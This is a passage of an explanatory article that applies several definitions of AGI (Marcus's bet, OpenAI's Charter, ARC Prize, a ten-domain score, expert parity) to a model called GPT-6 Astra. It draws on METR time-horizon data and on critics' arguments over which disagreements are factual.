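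The first two groups contain only six tasks, so to pass, a machine must also do at least two from the last group, which hardly any human could manage. Forrester objected that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. It also accused independent experts of moving the goalposts, and noted that Marcus had helped to develop the separate definition that scores ten domains. Marcus's tasks may be too demanding as a test of AGI, but he published them 20 months before Astra came out, so he didn't invent them to avoid admitting that Astra had succeeded.

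Astra has made progress on two of the bet's ten tasks. It quickly learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games, though they are much simpler than most commercial video games. It also translated the Navier–Stokes proof, but the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

### Two pioneers who disagree

Ben Goertzel and Joscha Bach told Musser why they thought current systems fell short. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it worked faster than he did but did nothing he couldn't do himself. This is a good reason to deny that Astra is a superintelligence but a weak objection to calling it human-level, because a machine that could do everything Goertzel can do would be at the human level.

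His complaint that Astra lacks a creative spark is more relevant, but he would need to say what counts as one. He doesn't dispute that language models are impressive. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023), written when the first claims appeared, acknowledges that these models could already do things many experts had expected only from systems with overall human-level competence.

Bach objects to how the models get their abilities. He thinks a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. This standard is coherent, but no human meets it either. A weaker standard, that an AGI should learn from about as little as people do, would exclude today's language models but not people.

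In a further argument for the other side, Agüera y Arcas told Musser he thinks language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it makes every other task possible, because predicting the next word takes a great deal of knowledge about the world. Musser points out that people can lose language through brain damage and still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models don't cleanly separate language from reasoning.

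### One model and five definitions

Applying several definitions of AGI to one model shows how much the answer depends on the definition. Astra is a good candidate because its record is public and both declarations were about it.

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended breadth (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Met | It handles an open-ended range of tasks, including unfamiliar ones |
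| Outperforming people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's Charter) | Untested | No broad comparison with workers |
| Learning any skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Untested | The evidence covers one kind of game |
| 100 points across ten domains (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Untested | The published totals are for GPT-4 and GPT-5 |
| Matching experts in every field | Unmet | Models still fall short of people at some work that requires judgment |

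**Open-ended breadth.** Astra does mathematics, writes software and operates programs made for people. It also worked out the rules of games that came without instructions, which is good evidence that it can do more than its training prepared it for. The definition requires competence rather than perfection, so failures on individual benchmarks don't disqualify Astra. This standard is easy to meet, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought models had met it three years earlier.

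**The Charter.** In *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*, Abdullahi (2026) noticed that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. Astra can use browsers and spreadsheets, which matters for office jobs, but this doesn't show that it outperforms the people who do those jobs.

The definition is probably unmet if "highly autonomous" is read strictly, as running a project for months. In METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. On tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached up to 27 hours, or about three and a half working days, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

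**Learning efficiency.** Astra used fewer actions than the median person on most levels of ARC Prize's games, but the games can't represent every skill people learn. Counting actions also leaves out what Astra knew beforehand. Astra fails Bach's standard, which counts everything a system has read.

**Ten domains.** Astra would probably score higher than GPT-5, but to count as AGI it would need full marks in all ten domains, including long-term memory, where GPT-5 scored zero. Brockman told Stratechery that written notes had taken models surprisingly far and that how a system remembers is a detail. Hendrycks and colleagues might dismiss such notes as another workaround, so whether Astra has long-term memory depends partly on whether its notes count.

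**Experts in every field.** One clear shortfall is enough to fail this definition, and METR found at least two in the models it tested, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. No person would meet this definition, so failing it is little evidence of whether Astra is at the human level.

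### Which disagreements are about facts

Agüera y Arcas and Bach would probably still disagree after seeing every possible test result, which suggests that their disagreement is not about facts. They could watch Astra work for a year, agree on everything it did, and still disagree about whether a system that had to read so much should be called AGI. The same is true of Marcus and Forrester's argument about whether an AGI should be able to write a prize-winning book.

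Astra's scores differ between ARC Prize's two harnesses, which raises a similar problem. Everyone accepts the scores, but people disagree about whether the adapted harness is part of Astra or outside help.

Strong benchmark results may not carry over to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on benchmarks with data OpenAI and Google had published about their own use of AI. The tasks that models were forecast to complete 80 per cent of the time were 33 times as long as those they completed at that rate inside OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those inside Google. If Naam is right, a model could do extremely well on tests and still be far from meeting the Charter's definition.

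METR's figures are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that different assumptions barely changed the speed of progress but did change the horizons. If the human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people differ from one another, a horizon would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon reported as 27 hours could really be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. More and better measurements could reduce this uncertainty.

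Maudlin's dispute with Chen and colleagues over whether good performance is enough for intelligence fits neither category well. No benchmark can settle it, but it isn't just about a word, since both sides are trying to describe the intelligence that people have.

Marcus and Brundage avoided much of this confusion by agreeing on the tasks, the pass mark and how to choose the judges before they argued about the outcome. They disagree mainly about what AI systems will be able to do by the end of 2027, though the judges may still have to decide what counts as a Pulitzer-calibre book.
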